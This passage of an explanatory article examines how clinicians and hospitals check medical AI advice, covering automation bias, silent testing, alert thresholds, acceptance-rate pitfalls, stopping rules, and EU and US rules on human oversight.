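How a clinician asks a colleague for a second opinion also matters. "What do you make of this scan?" is a better question than "The AI found pneumonia and I agree, do you?" because it doesn't reveal the AI's answer. Suppose a doctor has accepted 30 of an AI's mistakes. A colleague who reviews those cases without hearing the AI's answer might catch 70% of the mistakes, leaving nine. A colleague who first hears that the doctor and the AI agree might catch only 40%, leaving 18. These figures are invented, but the experiments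 on judging first suggest that the effect is real.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that hospitals could require written reasons or a second radiologist's opinion when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding. This would discourage careless overrides, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, and fear of blame may already push clinicians to agree.

### Matching the check to the task

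Most of these safeguards require the same amount of checking for every task. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu suggest varying it based on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate at the task, and whether the two tend to make different mistakes.

The earlier accuracy figures on when deferring is sensible show why both points matter. In every row below, the clinician is correct for 80% of patients, and the counts are per 1,000 patients.

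| AI's accuracy | Mistakes | Only the clinician right | Only the AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 80 | 180 |
| 90% | Often shared | 20 | 120 |
| 60% | Independent | 320 | 120 |
| 60% | Often shared | 250 | 50 |

The third column shows the most that the clinician's judgement could add to the AI's. The fourth shows what patients would lose if the clinician overruled the AI at every disagreement. When the AI is right only 60% of the time, clinicians have much more to gain than to lose by judging the case themselves and keeping their own answer.

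When an AI is right 90% of the time, clinicians should overrule it only for a specific reason, such as an examination finding that was never entered in the record. An AI with that accuracy makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If a clinician reading the same scans would make 80 of the same errors, looking at the scans again can correct at most 20. A different test would probably be a better use of the time, because it might be right where both the clinician and the AI are wrong.

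This approach is based on reasoning rather than trial results, and it is hard for one clinician to apply. Few doctors know their own accuracy on a task, let alone how often their mistakes match the AI's. The usefulness of a check also changes as models improve. One that caught many errors in 2024 may now mostly lead doctors to overrule good advice.

### Deciding whether a patient can go home

Suppose a 79-year-old man is on his fourth day in hospital with pneumonia, and software rates him "94% safe to discharge". Before opening the forecast, his doctor writes down that she thinks he could probably go home today. She then asks the five questions below, which are meant for a doctor using finished software to decide about one patient. Healthcare Purchasing News describes another five, from a 2025 paper on how physicians interact with AI, but most of those are about designing the software.

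| Step | What the doctor finds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down her own view first | Probably fit to go home | Tested, with mixed results |
| What exactly does the model predict? | No return to this hospital within 30 days | Reasonable, untested |
| On which patients did anyone test it? | Adults whom doctors had already sent home | Reasonable, untested |
| What can the model not see? | He lives alone up three flights of stairs, and his daughter is away until tomorrow | Reasonable, untested |
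| What would change her mind? | A fall in his oxygen level when he walks | Reasonable, though only other prompts for reflection have been tested |
| What would a wrong answer cost? | An emergency at home, or an unnecessary day in hospital | Reasonable, untested |

For this model, "safe" means less than it seems to, because a patient who died at home or went to a different hospital would count as a success.

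The choice of test patients matters even more. Only discharged patients can be readmitted, so the model was tested on people whom doctors had already judged fit to leave. Its 94% figure depends on that judgement. If the doctor sends the man home because of the forecast without judging his fitness herself, she removes a check that helped make the forecast accurate.

She should also check the information behind the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning. With only five patients, some of that variation was probably chance, but the AI's accuracy does depend on the images it gets. The equivalent here might be a note from last week that the man walks without difficulty.

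Before walking the patient along the ward, the doctor decides what result would change her mind, so that she can't easily explain it away afterwards. His oxygen level falls during the walk.

To weigh the costs, suppose that a failed discharge is ten times as bad as an unnecessary day in hospital, and that one more day would prevent the failure. If *p* is the chance that the discharge fails, keeping him is worthwhile when:

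10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The forecast implies a 6% risk, which on its own would be low enough to send him home. The doctor guesses that the fall in oxygen and the empty flat at least double that risk, to 12% or more, so she keeps him until his daughter returns tomorrow. If his oxygen level had stayed steady and his daughter had been at home, she could reasonably have followed the forecast.

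## What checks can hospitals and regulators impose?

The doctor deciding whether her pneumonia patient could go home had no way to know how often the tool's forecasts were wrong at her hospital. The hospital can find out by storing the predictions and comparing them with what happened to patients. It also decides when an alert appears and when to switch a tool off. Regulators mostly set rules for the companies that sell the software, and many of those rules depend on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes.

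### Running the model silently

In a silent test, the software makes predictions about the hospital's own patients, but staff don't see the predictions. Staff therefore can't respond to an alert with treatment that prevents the predicted event and makes a correct prediction look wrong.

Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model and found it less accurate before doctors had ordered the first lactate test. A hospital that wants warnings before its doctors are worried should measure this early accuracy separately, because an overall accuracy figure would not show the difference.

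The test has to include enough patients. Suppose the model catches about 60% of sepsis cases and the hospital wants to know this figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of patients with sepsis it needs is:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

If sepsis is as common as in the 2021 Michigan study, that takes about 5,600 hospital stays, which a large hospital might collect within a few months. Dialysis patients might make up 5% of stays, so an equally precise figure for them would take about 110,000 stays, assuming sepsis is equally common among them. Most hospitals would have to pool their results with others or accept a rougher estimate.

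Even a rough comparison by group can reveal errors that don't show up in the total. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of deteriorating, and 100 of them do, so its predictions look accurate overall. If 20 of the 100 dialysis patients deteriorated, and 80 of the other 900, the model underestimated the risk for dialysis patients by half and slightly overestimated it for everyone else. The hospital also has to compare predictions with the outcome it cares about, or it will repeat the mistake of treating cost as a measure of illness.

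A silent test can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. To learn that, the hospital could switch the tool on in some randomly chosen wards and compare their patients with patients in the other wards.

### Setting the threshold

The silent test also shows how many cases the hospital would catch or miss at each threshold. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorated, and the system flagged 100. The table adds a lower and a higher threshold.

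| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10 | 160 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| High | 18 | 32 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 12 more patients but adds 48 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing a patient is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches 10 more patients but adds 90 false alarms, so missing a patient would have to be more than nine times as bad to justify the change.

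The harm from a false alarm depends on what the protocol requires staff to do. A low alert threshold may be right if they only have to look at the patient, but it probably isn't if they have to give large amounts of fluid. The harm also rises with the number of alerts, because each one takes staff away from other patients and too many may lead them to stop responding.

In the Michigan study, the original Epic model raised about seven false alarms for every correct alert, and about 37 unhelpful alerts for every one that could have sped up a patient's treatment. A hospital should decide which ratio to use before it sets the alert threshold.

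### Who may override an alert

At Adam Hart's hospital, staff could in principle use their own judgment, but a doctor had to settle the argument over fluids. A clearer protocol would name who can stop each action. It could let any nurse delay a risky treatment until a doctor has examined the patient, and forbid the charge nurse from overruling the delay. Because delay is dangerous in sepsis, the protocol would also need to set a deadline for the doctor to arrive.

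Staff need protection to override alerts. The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone who overrides an alert in good faith, even if the alert turns out to be right. If nurses must write a reason only when they reject an alert, busy nurses have an incentive to accept it. The hospital could instead ask for a one-line reason in a random tenth of all cases, whether the nurse accepted or rejected the alert. These proposals are based on the nurses' accounts and the research on blame, not on trials.

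### Why a 95% acceptance rate can mislead

Hospitals can easily count how often staff accept an AI's advice, but that rate is a poor measure of whether staff are checking the advice. Suppose an AI gives 2,000 recommendations, 95% of which are right, and two groups of staff each accept 95% of them. One group could have rejected all 100 wrong recommendations, while the other rejected 100 at random and caught only about five of the wrong ones.

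| | Staff who reject only wrong advice | Staff who accept 95% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 100 | 5 |

The first group relies on the AI perfectly, while the second follows 95 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 95 pieces of right advice. If these are yes-or-no decisions, the second group gets 1,810 right, fewer than the 1,900 it would get right by accepting all the advice.

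The acceptance rate combines two other rates:

acceptance rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

When an AI is usually right, the overall rate at which staff accept its advice can't show whether they catch its errors, because the errors are too few to affect the total much. For example, if 95% of the advice is right and staff accept 95% of all advice, they could be accepting all of the right advice and none of the wrong advice, 94.7% of the right advice and all of the wrong advice, or anything in between.

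### Finding the mistakes that staff accept

Reviewing disagreements would distinguish the two groups in the table. Each group rejected 100 recommendations, but all 100 of those recommendations were wrong in the first group and only 5 were wrong in the second. A reviewer who checked 20 rejections from each group would see the difference.

But a third group might notice only absurd advice, rejecting 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations and accepting everything else. All its rejections would be correct, so a review of disagreements would make it look excellent even though it had missed 90 errors. The hospital must also review some accepted recommendations to find those errors. A random sample of 60 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one. The reviewers should judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, and use later evidence, such as a biopsy result, where it exists.

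Hospitals could also insert test cases with deliberately wrong advice. This directly measures *b*, the rate at which staff accept wrong advice, without waiting for real errors. The results are still imprecise. If staff accept the wrong advice in 6 of 20 test cases, their true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%.

A hospital should not put deliberately wrong advice in the record of a patient it is treating. Someone might act on it before the hospital could intervene, and the patient would gain nothing from the risk. Adding invented patients to a real queue is safer, but it takes time from patients who are waiting. Testing staff on past cases in a separate session avoids both problems, although staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

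Test cases also deceive staff. The hospital could reduce this problem by telling them beforehand that it uses such cases, showing them the right answer immediately after each one, and keeping individual results out of disciplinary decisions. Immediate answers would also give staff the kind of feedback that helped people in experiments learn when to trust an AI.

### When to withdraw a tool

A hospital can withdraw a tool more easily if it has decided in advance what would count as failure. Suppose the silent test showed that 30% of alerts were correct, and the tool produces 100 alerts a month. The hospital could agree to suspend the tool if fewer than 20 alerts were correct in any month. If the tool were still performing as it did in the test, chance alone would trigger this rule in about one month in 100.

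A tool's measured accuracy may fall because staff are preventing the events it predicts. Before abandoning the tool, the hospital could switch it off in randomly chosen wards and see whether patients there do worse than patients elsewhere. A sudden fall after a software update is more likely to be a fault, and every new version needs its own silent test, with its predictions hidden from staff.

UC Davis Health took about a year to drop the BioButton sensor, which had shown no clear advantage over the monitoring the hospital already used. A stopping rule agreed at the start might have ended the trial sooner.

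A hospital has to tell staff at once when it withdraws a tool or a tool breaks down. If nurses still believe that software is monitoring their patients, they may take the lack of alerts as reassurance.

### What the law and official guidance require

The main rules differ in whom they cover and whether anyone has to follow them.

| | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
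| EU AI Act, human oversight | Software providers and users such as hospitals | Law, but not applicable to medical devices until August 2028 |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Software companies | Current, not binding |
| US transparency rules for predictive tools | Developers of certified health record systems | Binding until 28 December 2026 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | American healthcare organisations | Current, voluntary |

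*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

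The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for hospitals that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health or safety, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help them review the advice that staff accepted.

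Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, these duties won't apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital that doesn't count as a public authority could therefore keep using an older system for years without these protections.

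The EU AI Act already requires providers and users of AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Until July, it required them to ensure that literacy.

The oversight rules could also change again before they apply. The European Commission (2025) proposed amending the AI Act's list of product laws as part of a revision of medical device law. The Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2026), objected that this would stop the human-oversight requirement from applying to medical AI. The July regulation moved machinery to a part of the list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. It also lets the Commission limit specific requirements where a product's own law already gives equivalent protection.

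### American rules for software companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which tools for health professionals fall outside that definition. A tool must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
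2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The guidance uses automation bias to interpret the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that the bias grows when people must act urgently, because they have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore remains a device. For example, the FDA may not oversee a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary records, but it does oversee one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would probably be a device too.

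The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the intended patients, the data the tool needs, how they developed and tested it, and how well it performed. The tool should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Companies may use other methods, and the guidance places no duties on hospitals.

Having time to review advice doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch its errors. Physicians in the first Qazi trial had more than 12 minutes per case, but errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores. The fourth condition concerns what a company intends its software to make possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but a company can meet the condition without showing how often clinicians reject the tool's wrong advice.

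The other American rules cover predictive tools supplied with electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies these record systems, and 99% of hospitals had a certified one in 2024. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* introduced the first transparency requirements for AI in certified systems. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers had to supply a "model card" for each predictive tool, with information such as its intended use, known risks, and the data used to train and validate it.

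According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, an ONC rule published on 28 October 2026 ends the requirements for model cards and for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools, effective 28 December. ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the model card information.

That is a weak reason to remove model cards altogether, because the committee that decides whether to buy a tool has time to read about its training data, even if a nurse responding to an alert does not. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would have to do more of the vetting themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification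 Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their agreements, because many features will now depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group may get the information, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power and is also less likely to test its own models.

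### Voluntary certification for hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published joint guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance comes closest to the hospital checks described above. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that it calls for policies on local validation, monitoring and use. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues write in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it also covers safety event reporting and bias assessment, and that it is not binding.

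In June 2026 CHAI released more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the guidance. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification assesses how an organisation governs AI and doesn't evaluate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore have a good policy on local validation and still use a sepsis model that performs badly. Patients and staff would learn more if hospitals also published each model's test results.

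### Should the law require a human reviewer?

The EU's oversight rules and the FDA's fourth condition are both based on the assumption that clinicians who can review an AI's advice will catch enough errors to make its use safer. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The evidence suggests that the value of oversight depends on how often the AI is wrong, how well reviewers recognise its errors, and how much harm each kind of error does.

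Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong advice and spoil a share *f* of its right advice. A wrong recommendation that gets through does *H* times as much harm as the rejection of a right one. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewers' time, review reduces harm when:

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two experiments described earlier give rough values for *c* and *f*.

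| | Intensive care simulation | Endoscopy study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice stopped or corrected (*c*) | 83% | 36% |
| Right advice rejected (*f*) | 29% | 19% |
| Error rate above which review helps, if *H* = 1 | 26% | 34% |

The endoscopists' review made the AI's results worse because the AI was wrong in only 15% of cases. In the intensive care simulation, the unsafe advice was an extreme dose, while a physician who rejected a safe dose could usually prescribe another reasonable one. If accepting an unsafe dose is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a safe one, review helps whenever the AI is wrong more than 1.7% of the time. The 83% figure came from errors that doctors could recognise, so it would be too high for subtle ones.

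The case for requiring a reviewer is therefore strongest when following a wrong recommendation could kill a patient and rejecting a correct one would do little harm. A clinician may also have information the software lacks, as Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. And a person at the bedside can stop a newly faulty system before the hospital has collected enough data to notice the fault.

The *JAMA* essay argues that doctors may make a good AI worse, and there are other arguments against a general review requirement. Regulators may accept a weaker product because they expect clinicians to catch its errors, and clinicians may then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Review also takes time. If a hospital's software produces 300 outputs a day and each takes two minutes to review, clinicians must spend a total of ten hours a day on review. The hospital might prevent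 more harm by spending some of those hours on patients the software is known to misjudge.

Ben Green, who criticizes policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms, has proposed institutional oversight instead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal, under which an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. In a hospital, the evaluation could include silent tests, comparisons between patient groups and reviews of AI advice that clinicians accepted. These can reveal the racial bias of a care-management algorithm, which doctors hardly corrected when they chose patients one at a time. But a committee that meets once a month can't catch mistakes in individual care as they happen, such as when a patient on dialysis is about to receive fluids.

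Regulators could keep requiring a reviewer but also ask for evidence that review works. Before selling a high-risk tool, a company would have to test it with clinicians like those who will use it, on cases that include the tool's own mistakes, and report how often they rejected its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. A comparison group working without the tool would show whether it helped. These trials would cost money and delay some useful products, and results might still be worse on a busy ward. For tools whose mistakes do little harm, a hospital's own monitoring may be enough.
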